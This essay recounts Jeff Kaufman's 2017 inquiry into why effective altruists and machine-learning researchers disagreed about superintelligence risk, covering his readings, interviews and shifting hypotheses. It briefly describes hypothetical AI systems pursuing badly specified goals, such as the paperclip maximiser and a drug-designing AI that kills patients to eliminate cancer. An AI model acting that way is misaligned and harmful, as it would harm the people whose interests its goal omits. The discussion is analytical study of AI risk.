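# Jeff Kaufman's 2017 superintelligence risk project: motivation, method and plan

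## Why did Jeff Kaufman look into AI risk in 2017, and what was the question?

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger in Boston, spent most of July 2017 trying to work out how much priority people should give to the risk of catastrophe from AI smarter than humans. The project grew out of a disagreement between two groups Kaufman knew well. By 2017, many members of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on ways to do the most good with a given amount of money and time, put AI risk ahead of every other cause. Kaufman also had many friends in machine learning (ML), the building of systems that learn from data or feedback instead of following hand-written rules, and none of them thought the risk was worth working on yet. Kaufman read the main texts, interviewed people from both groups and posted notes on a personal blog along the way.

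### What the disagreement was about

Kaufman's posts use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for machines as smart as humans. Superintelligence risk, which he also calls AI risk, is the risk of catastrophe from machines smarter than humans. In the best-known version of the worry, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a factory gives an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as it can. If the AI is capable enough, it turns first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips. The harm comes from the AI very effectively pursuing the flawed goal its makers gave it. The AI need not misunderstand anybody, as the charity evaluator GiveWell pointed out in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

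The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point mathematically in a passage that Kaufman (2017) quoted in the September write-up *Superintelligence Risk Project*. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only a smaller number of them, *k*, it will often push the other variables to extreme values. The objective doesn't penalize extreme values of those variables, and they may raise the system's score slightly. If people care about one of those variables, the "optimal" solution can be terrible for them. Kaufman added that specifying what we care about is hard, but did not think this was a big problem yet, because getting AI systems to do anything at all was also hard in 2017.

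People who wanted to do technical work on the problem took two quite different approaches. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, pursued agent foundations, its name for mathematical and philosophical work on how an ideal AI should reason and make decisions. MIRI reasoned that nobody may be able to correct a sufficiently capable system once it exists, and that even minor design mistakes could be catastrophic, so designers need a satisfying theory before they build. The Concrete Problems approach, named after the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by the ML researcher Dario Amodei and others, starts from existing systems. Its researchers look for improvements to current ML that also make it safer, such as having a system learn its goal from human feedback instead of from a hand-coded formula. Before the project, Kaufman had come across only MIRI's approach,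 which is relevant to the doubts described below.

The most explicit claim that AI risk should come first came from 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It ranks the world's problems by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few people already work on them) and solvability (how far extra work would help). According to EA Concepts, an online reference work on effective altruism, the 2016 ranking scored ten areas, and a difference of two points meant a factor of ten in how promising an area was. Risks from AI had the top score. Health in the developing world, which many people had joined effective altruism to work on, had the lowest, more than six points down, making it over a thousand times less promising. That ratio held only on the organization's baseline assumptions, which readers could vary by taking a quiz. AI has kept the top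 place ever since, as 80,000 Hours noted in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* in 2025.

### From Google to Wave to a list of options

Kaufman had joined Google to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Kaufman donated over half a million dollars in nearly five years there, according to *Leaving Google, Joining Wave*, a January 2017 post. The post announced a move to Wave, a company building a mobile money system for a low-income country. The new job paid about half as much, and Kaufman planned to give away 30% of income instead of 50%, which would cut annual donations from $150,000 to about $50,000.

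The post includes a rough calculation to justify this. Kaufman assumed three years on the project, a personal share of the credit that shrank with the number of employees, an even chance of failure, and mobile money reaching a large poor country one year sooner if the project succeeded. Under those assumptions, the work was worth more than twice the donations Kaufman could have made by staying. More money had also become available in effective altruism, and Kaufman suspected that an extra dollar now did about as much good as a dollar to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and less than a dollar to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. GiveWell estimated that a dollar to the Against Malaria Foundation did about five times as much good as a dollar to GiveDirectly.

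By early 2017 Kaufman had decided that the work itself could matter more than the salary. Wave laid Kaufman off on 19 June because it had concluded that engineers living in the United States were badly placed to build a payment system in East Africa. Kaufman's family did not want to move there.

A day later, in *What's Next?*, Kaufman (2017) compared possible jobs by how much better the world would be if Kaufman did them than if Kaufman didn't. Kaufman needed to earn some money, wanted to stay in Boston and work about 45 hours a week, and disliked working remotely. The default was to go back to earning to give as a programmer, at Google or a competitor. But many people in EA now thought the movement needed talent more than money, which made other options worth considering: starting an organization, working in AI, working in biotechnology, or taking a job at an existing EA organization. Each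 had an obvious drawback. Running an organization would be less certain and make it hard to limit hours, a software engineer in biotech would mostly support the biologists, and the EA jobs were nearly all remote.

Kaufman's inquiry began as part of a job search. AI was on the list because, over the previous couple of years, many people Kaufman respected had come to see AI risk as the most valuable focus for the movement. Kaufman was "less convinced", but thought the subject deserved more time. If it proved worth working on, Kaufman could take an engineering job related to machine learning, which would combine donations with relevant experience, or do a PhD, with MIT and Harvard both close by.

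### The doubts of 2015

Kaufman's doubts predated the project. In August 2015 he gave a talk at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference, on why effective altruists should prioritize global poverty. AI was already getting a lot of the movement's attention. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls going to an Effective Altruism Global event that year with bednets and cage-free eggs in mind, and being surprised by how much of the discussion was about AI risk.

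In *Why Global Poverty?*, a text version of the talk, Kaufman (2015) based the case for giving to global poverty on how little it cost to help. By GiveWell's very rough estimates, bednets saved a life for about $2,300 and deworming tablets bought a year of healthy life for about $75, while Britain's health service would pay up to about $50,000 for such a year. Kaufman then compared poverty with other causes, including existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and placed these risks on a continuum. Asteroids were at one end, well understood and reasonably well funded, so one more donor would add little. AI was at the other end. Hardly anyone was working on it, which counted in its favor, but Kaufman could not see how anyone would know whether they were making progress.

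The argument depended on feedback loops. People do well when they find out quickly whether what they did worked, and otherwise they "tend to go in random directions". Feedback is already poor in charity, because donors are buying something for somebody else and may never hear that it failed to arrive. Kaufman thought the problem was much worse in AI safety. Researchers could reason that a safe AI needs certain properties and that certain theorems would help in getting them, then prove the theorems. Mathematicians might even admire the results. But if the researchers had been wrong about which mathematics would be useful, they would never get any sign of it, and the work would still seem to be going well.

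This passage is about one way of doing safety research, although the talk presented the difficulty as one with AI risk in general. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"*, Kaufman (2022) described it as mainly a criticism of MIRI's approach, made about a year before the Concrete Problems paper appeared. Someone who trains a system on human feedback can at least check whether it then does what people asked. That check may not reveal much about a far more capable system, but it is a feedback loop of some kind. So the 2015 objection could be entirely sound against theorem-proving and still leave open whether other work on AI risk was worthwhile.

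Kaufman wrote the talk in two hours, after a mix-up about the format, and warned that it was less well grounded than it should have been. A long reply, *On 'Why Global Poverty?' and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts*, appeared on the forum LessWrong in early 2016. It splits Kaufman's question about progress in two. The first question is whether people who work on existential risk can observe the effects of their work and correct course. The critic granted that they cannot, at least not in the way an experimenter can. The second is whether they can have any confidence in those effects without observing them, and the critic thought the answer could be yes. The founders of the Against Malaria Foundation, for example, had to choose bednets before they had seen their own plan work. The critic also imagined a driver on an empty road who passes a man with a flat tire and then notices someone lying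 motionless further on. The driver knows how to change a tire and has no medical training, but it would be absurd to help the man with the tire instead for that reason.

The critic is right that people can reason their way to true beliefs before the evidence comes in, and that high stakes can justify work whose outcome is uncertain. But the examples in the reply favor the critic's side too much, because both involve feedback that eventually arrives. The bednet founders could count malaria cases afterwards, and the driver who walks over to the motionless figure will learn within a minute whether the person is breathing. Kaufman's complaint was about work where feedback might never come. The critic partly conceded this, calling the situation "not optimal" and comparing AI risk to a case with no second try.

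The critic's closing suggestion has held up better. The critic suggested that if nobody knows how to tell which work reduces existential risk, finding out is itself a promising thing to work on. In 2022 Kaufman took nearly the same position. He called the old search for a "sweet spot" between well-understood risks and unmeasurable ones mostly wrong, because it had overlooked the value of learning more about neglected risks. People still disagree about a related question when they rank causes. 80,000 Hours says one of the most important and controversial drivers of its ranking is its relative openness to problems where it is unclear what to do, or even whether work on them has much effect.

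### Two questions in one post

In *Looking into AI Risk*, posted on 26 June 2017, a week after the lay-off, Kaufman contrasted the views of respected friends in effective altruism and the 80,000 Hours ranking with those of friends in machine learning. Kaufman found this level of disagreement "very strange, and kind of worrying", and set aside a few days to understand where it came from. A week later, Kaufman had extended the project to about a month. The post announcing the extension, *Superintelligence Risk Project* (Kaufman, 2017), described a "disconnect" between people who would strongly prioritize the risk and a mainstream ML view that work on it was not useful, "at least not currently".

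Kaufman's stated aim was to explain why two groups of capable people disagreed so sharply about AI risk. That is a different question from whether effective altruists were right to put so much weight on AI risk, though the two are easy to confuse. Kaufman needed an answer to the second question to make a career decision, and so did anyone taking advice from 80,000 Hours.

Kaufman did not explain this step, but his reasoning can be inferred. A programmer without research experience in ML was unlikely to work out in a few weeks how dangerous future AI would be. Asking each side for its reasons and finding where their reasoning diverges is much more manageable. It could also help directly if one group has never heard the other's best argument.

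GiveWell had already tried something similar. In its early work on global catastrophic risks, it set out to learn why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments about AI, then paused when it heard of a conference on the subject, which its staff attended. The staff also asked senior computer scientists for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risk, and found the answers largely unconvincing. Many critics were arguing against the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, rather than the concern about a badly specified goal. Prominent researchers had signed an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, and one of its linked documents mentioned loss of control. GiveWell reasoned that if some signatories had not meant to endorse research on loss of control, then people well placed to examine the question were probably not doing so, which was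 a reason to lean towards concern.

This shows that the explanation for a disagreement can help determine who is right, so it matters a lot that the explanation is correct. ML researchers' lack of interest in the risk is expert evidence against working on it if they had looked and found nothing useful to do, but it is little evidence about whether the risk is real if they had never looked. Under the 80,000 Hours criteria, the researchers' absence makes the problem more neglected, but their reasons for staying away may mean it is less solvable.

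Many possible explanations for the disagreement would not settle it. The two groups might differ over a forecast that nobody in 2017 could check, such as how closely AGI will resemble current systems. They might differ over how much to value work that will probably achieve nothing but could matter enormously. Or they might disagree for social reasons, because effective altruists hear a lot about AI risk from people they trust, while ML researchers mostly hear about it from outsiders. Even if that explained each group's beliefs, the beliefs themselves would still need checking.

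The groups may also not have contradicted each other as flatly as Kaufman's framing suggests. His friends in ML thought the risk was not worth working on *now*, but they could have thought so and still agreed that AI smarter than humans would be dangerous. If they believed both, the disagreement was about timing and whether present work would be useful later. His friends' views were also not necessarily representative of the field. GiveWell cited polls in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines being able to do most human professions within 10 to 40 years, and ML researchers wrote the Concrete Problems paper.

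### What Kaufman hoped to get out of it

Kaufman thought the project could be useful in two ways. If AI risk still looked like a poor place to work after a closer look, Kaufman might be able to convince other effective altruists of that. 80,000 Hours and others were steering a lot of people into the field, and if they were overvaluing it, those people could do more good elsewhere. If Kaufman instead came to think the risk deserved attention, Kaufman might be able to persuade some friends in ML, and work in the area that suited a programmer might be Kaufman's own next job. Kaufman started from the first view, writing of "still" thinking that AI risk was not a valuable place to be working. That is firmer than the "less convinced" of six days earlier.

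Kaufman claimed to be in a good position to do this, being close to both groups and having some technical background and time. The closeness was probably the most useful. People in both camps would talk frankly to Kaufman, who had no professional need to defend a decade or so of assumptions shared with either side.

Kaufman had no job in AI safety or ML research to protect, but did have a different stake after years of donating and speaking within effective altruism, and had publicly argued one side in the 2015 talk. Kaufman's technical background was a weaker qualification. Programming experience helps someone follow an explanation of how an ML system works, but it does not make them a good judge when two ML researchers disagree about where the field is heading.

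In *Looking into AI Risk*, Kaufman (2017) also admitted two ways the project could fail: never getting to the root of the disagreement, or getting there and convincing nobody else. The post doesn't mention a third possibility, which is that Kaufman might find exactly where the two groups disagree, describe it in a way both accept, and still be unable to say which is right.

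## How did Kaufman plan to find out?

Kaufman's plan, which he gave in one line of *Looking into AI Risk*, was to read for background, talk to a lot of people, and write things up. In practice the steps overlapped. He began the interviews before he had finished the reading, and he usually posted notes on a conversation within a few days.

### The reading list

The first version of Kaufman's reading list had ten named pieces, plus anything that looked relevant in an AI safety syllabus from 80,000 Hours. He later added nine more, and other people suggested at least some of the reading.

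The introductory readings were an 80,000 Hours article on the "control problem" and a long post by Tim Urban on the blog Wait But Why. Next came Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, by far the longest item. These readings overlap quite a bit. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, described Urban's post as largely a layperson's attempt to summarize Bostrom's book.

The technical material covered both approaches to safety research. For the Concrete Problems approach, Kaufman included the paper itself and a newer one, by some of the same researchers, on learning from human preferences. For the theoretical approach, he included a talk by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on why alignment is hard. He also included three essays by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, one of them on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built by extending and scaling current techniques, with no new insight into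 intelligence. The remaining items were a survey of proposed responses to catastrophic AGI risk and an essay on what AI might mean for future suffering.

The funders' reports were later additions. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written two pieces on why the organization cared about AI risk. Luke Muehlhauser had reviewed the evidence on when AGI might arrive and collected replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander also answered the skeptics. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he complained that press stories kept quoting the same few doubters, and he listed prestigious researchers who had made strong statements of concern. Because he selected researchers who were concerned, his list shows that they exist but not how common they are.

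Kaufman noticed that his list included replies to skeptics but hardly any work by the skeptics themselves. Every author on the original list thought people should prioritize AI risk, except Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer who had criticized Bostrom's argument in a talk at a web conference in Zagreb. Ceglowski (2016), in *Superintelligence*, began with the physicists who checked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, and who could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He then laid out the premises that Bostrom's argument needs. Ceglowski was a reasonable choice of critic, but Kaufman had set out to explain the views of ML researchers, and Ceglowski was not one. A later addition, the computer scientist Ernest Davis's critical review of Bostrom's book, came closer.

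Kaufman therefore asked readers for pieces in which ML experts explained why they did not give AI risk a high priority, "if they exist". Such pieces may have been scarce, since people who think a subject isn't worth their time seldom write at length about why. Open Philanthropy had resorted to treating an online discussion of Bostrom's book as broadly representative of the skeptics' arguments. Kaufman would have to learn most of the skeptical side from interviews.

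By 3 July, Kaufman had read about two thirds of the suggested pieces. These made up nearly all of the suggested material by word count, mostly because they included Bostrom's book. He had also talked to one person in each camp, had a few more conversations scheduled and was trying to arrange others.

### The interviews

GiveWell had also talked to researchers. It depended mainly on these conversations because it could not find a single written source that gave a basic sense of recent progress in AI. It planned to publish extensive notes from one of the conversations.

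Kaufman's interviews were informal, with no common list of questions. He published summaries in his own words instead of transcripts, mixed in his own reactions, and called the first one a "rough summary" of what he had learned. A summary is much easier to read than a transcript, but readers often can't tell whether Kaufman or the interviewee raised a point, or how firmly the interviewee put it.

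Kaufman let each interviewee choose between no write-up, an anonymous one and one under their own name. They could decide at any time, even after he had prepared a draft, because he didn't want to publish anything against their wishes. One person withdrew a draft after a lot of back and forth over it. Another, a researcher at a large industry lab, agreed to publication if Kaufman left out their name, affiliation and gender.

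This probably made people franker, and it let them correct Kaufman's account of their views. It also gave them a veto, so the project's public record contains only what people were willing to have published.

### Amodei, Littman and Wiedenbeck

Kaufman published three conversations under the interviewee's name. The first was with Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Kaufman (2017) said he asked Amodei because Amodei did ML research and was also concerned about AI risk, which put him in a good position to see the whole issue.

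Amodei divided intelligence into making predictions about the environment, acting on those predictions, and having and pursuing complex goals. Researchers had worked mostly on prediction and action, which made sense because many hard problems have goals that are easy to write down, such as winning at Go or recognizing handwriting. But for many other tasks, people know a good result when they see one and can't turn it into a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behavior during training. In 2017 this mostly limited what people could use learning systems for. Amodei worried that if prediction and action got far ahead of work on goals, people might reach AGI with very little experience of specifying complex goals, and get them wrong.

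Amodei's group wrote the human preferences paper to try to help the goal side keep up. People watched pairs of short video clips of a system's behavior and picked the better clip in each pair. Constant feedback would have been impractical, so the researchers trained a model to predict people's judgments, and the system could then request feedback only where it was most uncertain. Amodei also wanted more work on transparency, which means understanding how a system arrives at its answers, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a system fail.

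Amodei thought all such work should be worth doing as ML research even for someone who didn't care about long-term safety, since this would give researchers an empirical feedback loop. Kaufman noted that this closely matched his 2015 doubts about mathematical safety work. He asked why altruists needed to pay for this work when companies also want their systems to do what they are told. Amodei answered that companies tend to underinvest in transparency and safety because these areas are difficult and their benefits are mostly long-term. He added that there were far more promising research directions than researchers, so which ones were pursued depended heavily on what individual researchers happened to find interesting. The answer led Kaufman to drop one of his early explanations for the disagreement.

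Amodei thought the risk was much higher if AGI needed only extensions of existing systems and a lot of scaling. If it needed many new breakthroughs or much more computing power, research on goals would have more time to catch up.

Kaufman spoke with Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University who worked in machine learning, because Littman didn't think work on long-term AI risk was valuable and Kaufman wanted to better understand why (Kaufman, 2017, *Conversation with Michael Littman*). Littman expected that people would probably build AGI eventually, but he thought it was very far off, mainly in terms of the technical and conceptual work still to do. He also expected it to take a long time. He did not believe that deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce AGI without new ideas about intelligence.

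Part of this came from Littman's own experience. He had become less impressed with deep learning since starting to work in it, because it was more brittle than he had expected. When he tried to replicate results, he often found that the systems did much worse unless a number of parameters were in just the right range. He concluded that AGI was still many breakthroughs away and that nobody could productively work on its risks yet.

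Littman also worried that the AI risk community was making deductions that were consistent with each other but untested in the world. He argued that since we can't tell whether that is progress, it probably isn't. This is very close to Kaufman's 2015 objection. When Kaufman asked whether he meant MIRI, Littman said its work was one example of the approach and that he wasn't trying to single it out. He was friendlier to Concrete Problems, which he had skimmed. He thought getting better at specifying what we care about was a great research problem, and he was working on it himself, but he didn't see how it would help with AGI when we know nothing about what AGI would look like.

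In a follow-up email, Littman objected to the assumption that more raw computation would yield much more of whatever makes intelligence powerful. He wrote that physicists can extrapolate from what they know to distant galaxies, but that intelligence is not a physical quantity and we easily misread our own introspections about it. This is a fair warning about weak theories, and it resembles Ceglowski's point about the atomic bomb, but it has proved a poor guide to what scaling would do. Researchers have since trained far larger neural networks with far more computation, and these systems can do a great deal that Littman's argument gave no reason to expect. Even in 2017, if nobody understood intelligence well enough to predict the effects of scaling, it was hard to be confident that it would fail.

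The third conversation was with Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College. In *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck*, Kaufman (2017) found Wiedenbeck's views fairly similar to Littman's. Both thought AGI was possible and could be a serious problem, but that people couldn't productively work on it yet. Wiedenbeck had looked at Concrete Problems and the human preferences paper before they talked, so Kaufman could ask what he thought the research was missing. Wiedenbeck thought both papers were good ML work but very unlikely to make AGI safer, because the systems that get us to AGI would look very different from current ones.

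One of Wiedenbeck's reasons concerned utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much somebody prefers it. He thought a lot of the research on learning from humans depended on learning these functions. He said economists use them because they make the mathematics tractable, but that they describe actual human behavior badly. He expected the approach to solve some problems well, and thought it very unlikely, though not impossible, that it would lead to AGI.

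This doesn't quite answer Amodei's argument. He had said that people would need to be good at specifying goals by the time they reached AGI, however they got there, not that learning people's preferences would produce it. The criticism of utility functions could still weaken his case, because a system that learns a bad model of what people want may pursue the wrong thing, but Kaufman doesn't make that point in his summary. He and Wiedenbeck instead tried to work out why AGI would look so different, and couldn't make progress. Wiedenbeck thought there were deep questions about what intelligence is, and that answering them would lead to very different systems, in which deep learning might handle specific problems but probably wouldn't be a critical component.

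### Testing ideas on readers

Kaufman's dated index, *Posts :: airisk*, lists twelve posts on the project between 26 June and 15 September, ten of them in July. In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update*, Kaufman (2017) said he was posting along the way because it helped with motivation and let other people understand how he was approaching the question.

It also let readers catch mistakes early. In *Technical Distance to AGI*, Kaufman (2017) guessed at what divided the ML researchers he had spoken to, gave rough probabilities, and said he hadn't checked the guess with any of them. He asked for comments first and planned to write back to the researchers afterwards to ask whether he had captured their views. A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II*, Kaufman (2017) called the guess incorrect and pointed readers to three of the comments, including one by Amodei. He also recommended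 a comment by Amodei on the Wiedenbeck post. Kaufman never reported getting two interviewees to talk to each other, so the comments were the closest thing to a debate between them.

In the interviews, skeptics often wanted an example of the catastrophe Kaufman was asking about, but he had never seen one that made him think "yes, I see how that could happen". So in the post *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, Kaufman (2017) collected five examples and asked whether anyone had better ones. In the example from 80,000 Hours, a drug company's AI has the goal of reducing cancer. It designs a drug that works very well for years and then kills everyone who took it, because dead people don't get cancer. Kaufman mentioned this example to someone who passed the complaint on, and he later heard that 80,000 Hours might replace it. Two days after Kaufman's post, Dai (2017) linked to it from LessWrong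 in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk (by Jeff Kaufman)* and pointed out a reply by Yudkowsky.

The people who answered were not neutral, however. Amodei, Christiano and Yudkowsky, who wrote several of the comments Kaufman recommended, all worked on AI safety. Public feedback was probably a good way to catch unfair accounts of the worried side, but an ML researcher with no interest in the subject had little reason to read the posts or correct them.

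### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

Kaufman could have relied on existing surveys. Scott Alexander reported on his blog, Slate Star Codex, how AI experts rated the value of working on the alignment of AI goals now, compared with other problems in the field. About 63% called it less valuable or much less valuable, 28% as valuable, and about 8% more valuable. A survey is far better evidence of how common a view is than a handful of conversations, but it reveals very little about why people hold the view. Alexander had to guess that the experts might find the danger plausible but see little point in working on it yet.

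Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, used a questionnaire to look for the reasons. ML researchers rated on a five-point scale how much concerns about AI came from misunderstandings of AI research, then described the most important misunderstandings in their own words. The free-text question allows some unexpected answers, but both questions start from the idea that somebody has misunderstood something.

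Through conversation, Kaufman learned things he would hardly have known to ask about. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, Kaufman (2017) reported that many ML researchers were unaware of any effort to reduce the risk. One who did know had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky, effective altruism and everything else they associated with him, and cited his 2003 web page about recruiting AI programmers as the work of a crank. Kaufman read the page and wrote to Yudkowsky, who compared it to an old paper that science has moved on from but that he wouldn't retract. A survey would have recorded that this researcher gave AI risk a low priority, but it wouldn't have turned up the web page. Littman's distinction between years and breakthroughs would also have been lost if researchers had been asked only for a date.

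Kaufman also complained that people seemed to answer surveys off the cuff. This applies to his interviews too, though less strongly. Littman had only skimmed the paper he was judging, and he struggled when Kaufman asked him to suppose that current techniques were enough for AGI. But in an interview, Kaufman could at least see when an answer was shaky and report it.

The sample was small and far from random. Kaufman published only four conversations, the three above and the anonymous one. In *Conversation with an AI Researcher*, Kaufman (2017) described the anonymous researcher as a friend from outside effective altruism, and so more representative of researchers in general. They hadn't met through a shared interest in EA causes, which avoids one bias, but one friend is still a very small sample. Kaufman's statement that most ML researchers thought AGI was too far away to work on was an impression,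 and the survey figures support it better than his interviews do.

Without fixed questions, the answers are also hard to compare. The write-ups show that Kaufman asked Amodei the question about companies and Littman the hypothetical about current techniques, but not that he asked everyone either question. Nobody could repeat the exercise to see whether opinions had shifted, whereas AI Impacts has rerun its survey three times since 2016. Other researchers have since combined structure with discussion, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2023 with eleven skeptics and eleven people concerned about AI.

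Kaufman talked to more people than he wrote about. In the second week of July alone, he spoke to three ML researchers besides Wiedenbeck and expected to publish notes from only one of them. The final post thanks fifteen people by name and several anonymously, but this isn't a count of interviews, since one of the fifteen, David Chudzicki, was a housemate with whom Kaufman talked the project over. Nobody from MIRI appears in the four published conversations, even though its approach was a main point of dispute. Readers got Littman's objection to MIRI's case directly from him, but had to rely on MIRI's writings and other people's summaries for the case itself.

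Kaufman's own knowledge of ML was probably the most important limit. A specialist could have named a specific ability that current systems lacked, suggested how more training might supply it, and asked Wiedenbeck what would still be missing. Wiedenbeck's answer might have moved the discussion forward, or turned out to rest only on intuition. In September, Kaufman wrote that it was possible to understand these questions better, but only with much deeper ML knowledge than he had.

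## How did Kaufman's account of the disagreement change during July?

When Kaufman extended the project on 3 July, he already had five guesses about where the disagreement might lie, which he put as questions:

- Could people reach AGI with current approaches, some fairly simple extensions and a lot more scale?
- Is it worth working on problems that are probably not the right ones? Even if AGI turns out to look different, trying to control current systems might teach researchers enough to put them in a better position later.
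- Do researchers need a strong theoretical foundation, or is it enough to understand the technology as an engineer does, well enough to make it do things?
- Is this much like normal engineering, so that companies will mostly solve the problem because they want their systems to do what they're told?
- Will ML researchers take the risk seriously as AGI gets closer, or do they think it will never be a real problem?

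All five are about people's reasons. Kaufman didn't list the possibility that the people making the case had put ML researchers off, although he was worried about this two weeks later.

### Three views instead of two

By 10 July, Kaufman was describing three main views instead of two sides. He thought most ML researchers, and a high fraction of ML practitioners, believed that AGI was too far away for anyone to tell what it would be like, so nobody could make progress on its risks yet. They saw the Concrete Problems approach as good ML with no extra value for reducing the risk.

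Another group thought AGI might come soon from systems similar to current ones, so they considered it important to improve those systems' alignment, transparency and robustness. Some in this group expected AGI later but thought what researchers learned now would carry over. Kaufman found this view especially common among researchers working on AGI, less common in ML generally and uncommon among practitioners.

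MIRI held that designers need a theory first, a view relatively popular in effective altruism. Kaufman's list of what the theory had to cover included logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what you already know but would take too long to work out.

This was a change from the "disconnect" Kaufman had described a week earlier. ML researchers disagreed among themselves on one question, and people who worried about AI risk disagreed among themselves on another. An effective altruist who trusted MIRI and an ML researcher who worked on human feedback could both rank the risk highly, yet each think the other's research was unlikely to help.

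Kaufman matched each division to a question. The first, whether AGI will look like current systems, seemed to be the main difference between people who thought it was too soon to work on the risk and those who wanted to make current systems safer. The second, whether progress requires application (constant testing in real systems), seemed to be the main reason ML people doubted MIRI's approach. The third, whether safety requires proof, seemed to be the main reason MIRI's side doubted the Concrete Problems approach, which offers only observations that a system has behaved well so far.

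The questions about application and proof are separate, and someone could answer yes to both. That person would think that theory can't advance without real systems to test it on, and that tests on real systems can never make anyone confident enough, so they would find neither research program promising. Kaufman's word "proof" also makes MIRI sound stricter than it was. MIRI wanted enough basic theory that designers wouldn't have to guess at the most important decisions, but it didn't expect AGI code to be free of bugs or literally proven safe.

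### What happened to the five guesses

Kaufman revisited his original list in the same update. He kept the question about scaling but reworded it as whether AGI will look like current systems, which he called pretty much the same. The new wording is slightly broader, because AGI might need two or three new ideas and still resemble current systems closely enough for today's safety work to apply.

The question about theory also remained, but narrowed to whether safety requires proof. The question about application did not clearly match anything on the 3 July list. It is close to Kaufman's 2015 complaint about feedback, which Littman had just raised again.

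The value of working on problems that are probably the wrong ones remained an open question. Kaufman suspected that effective altruists were more comfortable with work that would probably be useless but would be very valuable if it wasn't. He had in mind chances of around 15%, not the tiny chance of an enormous reward in Pascal's Wager. He also thought people had different expectations about how much current work would transfer. These explanations are distinct, because two people could agree that a research project had a 15% chance of mattering and still disagree about whether to do it, or they could be equally willing to take long shots and disagree because one of them thought the chance was 2%.

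Kaufman dropped the question about companies because Amodei had convinced him that companies would do too little safety research, given that its benefits are greater in the long run than in the short run. A company with a misbehaving warehouse robot, for example, will pay for research until the robot works. It has much less reason to keep looking for a general method that would also work on a far more capable system 20 years later.

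This is a good reply to the idea that companies' self-interest is enough, but it doesn't show how large the gap in research is. A lot of basic research has benefits that arrive too late for the company funding it, but not all of it is a top priority for donors. The gap should also shrink as AGI gets closer, because the long-run benefits then become short-run ones. Amodei would presumably answer that by then it may be too late to get the necessary experience.

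The argument also didn't justify taking the question off a list of possible causes of disagreement, as Kaufman did. If many ML researchers believed that normal engineering would take care of safety, that would help explain why they gave the risk a low priority, even if Amodei was right that the belief was mistaken. Kaufman seems to have moved here from asking why people disagreed to asking who was right.

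Kaufman also dropped the question of whether ML researchers would come to take the risk seriously. Kaufman had found that people in ML who thought AGI was close generally did take it seriously, and that many of them worked on it. This is encouraging but weak evidence about other researchers. Some of these people may have thought hard about how soon AGI could arrive because they were already worried about AI. Researchers who still expected AGI to be far off might react differently once they changed their minds.

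### The 10% hypothesis

The next day, Kaufman tried to reduce the disagreement within ML to one number, the chance that current systems would lead to AGI within ten years. He guessed that most of the people he had talked to would agree that at 10%, the questions in the Concrete Problems paper would be very important for safety, while at under 1%, they would still be interesting and useful research questions but not "altruistically important".

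Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that current systems will lead to AGI within ten years, and Bob thinks the chance is 0.5%. Let *V* be the value of doing the safety work now if that happens, and assume for the moment that the work has no altruistic value otherwise. Its expected value is then 0.1*V* for Alice and 0.005*V* for Bob, a 20-fold difference. If the best other use of their time is worth 0.03*V*, Alice should work on safety and Bob should do something else, even though they agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the research would help.

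If the hypothesis were true, Bob should change his priorities when Alice convinces him that the chance is 10%, and Alice should change hers when Bob convinces her that it is 0.5%. Two researchers who assign the same probability should give the work about the same priority. Anyone advising effective altruists on their careers could largely ignore the other arguments and concentrate on improving the forecast.

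Kaufman already had some evidence against the idea that prosaic AGI was the main thing Littman and people like Amodei disagreed about. To test it, he had asked Littman what people should work on if AGI needed only a lot more engineering on current technology. Littman thought that even then, he probably wouldn't put loss of control among the most urgent issues. If prosaic AGI were the main disagreement, Littman's answer should have been much closer to Amodei's position.

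Littman's answer shouldn't be given too much weight. He found the scenario hard to imagine because it was so far from what he believed, and he wasn't sure what he would think if he were in it. Kaufman also hadn't given him a date, so Littman may have been imagining AGI in 50 years. Still, the answer suggests that Littman's *V* may have been much lower than Amodei's. If Bob thinks loss of control is unlikely or easy to fix, convincing him that AGI is near won't necessarily make him want to work on the problem.

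The other half of the hypothesis also has a problem. A day earlier, Kaufman had described people who expected AGI to be further off but still valued work on current systems because they thought its lessons would transfer. If the work in the example is worth 0.05*V* even when current systems don't lead to AGI within ten years, Alice's expected value rises to 0.145*V* and Bob's to about 0.055*V*. Both values are above the 0.03*V* they could get elsewhere, so both should work on safety, although they disagree about the forecast as much as before.

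Kaufman's number also combined technical distance, meaning whether AGI would look like current systems, with time. He was trying to keep the two apart, and wrote that he was interested in technical distance and not just in how long AGI would take, but his ten-year limit was about time. Someone who expects current methods to reach AGI in 25 years, after a huge increase in computing power, could put the ten-year chance below 1% and still have good reason to study those methods. By 14 July, after talking to Wiedenbeck, Kaufman was listing technical distance and whether current work would transfer as separate points on which people's intuitions differed.

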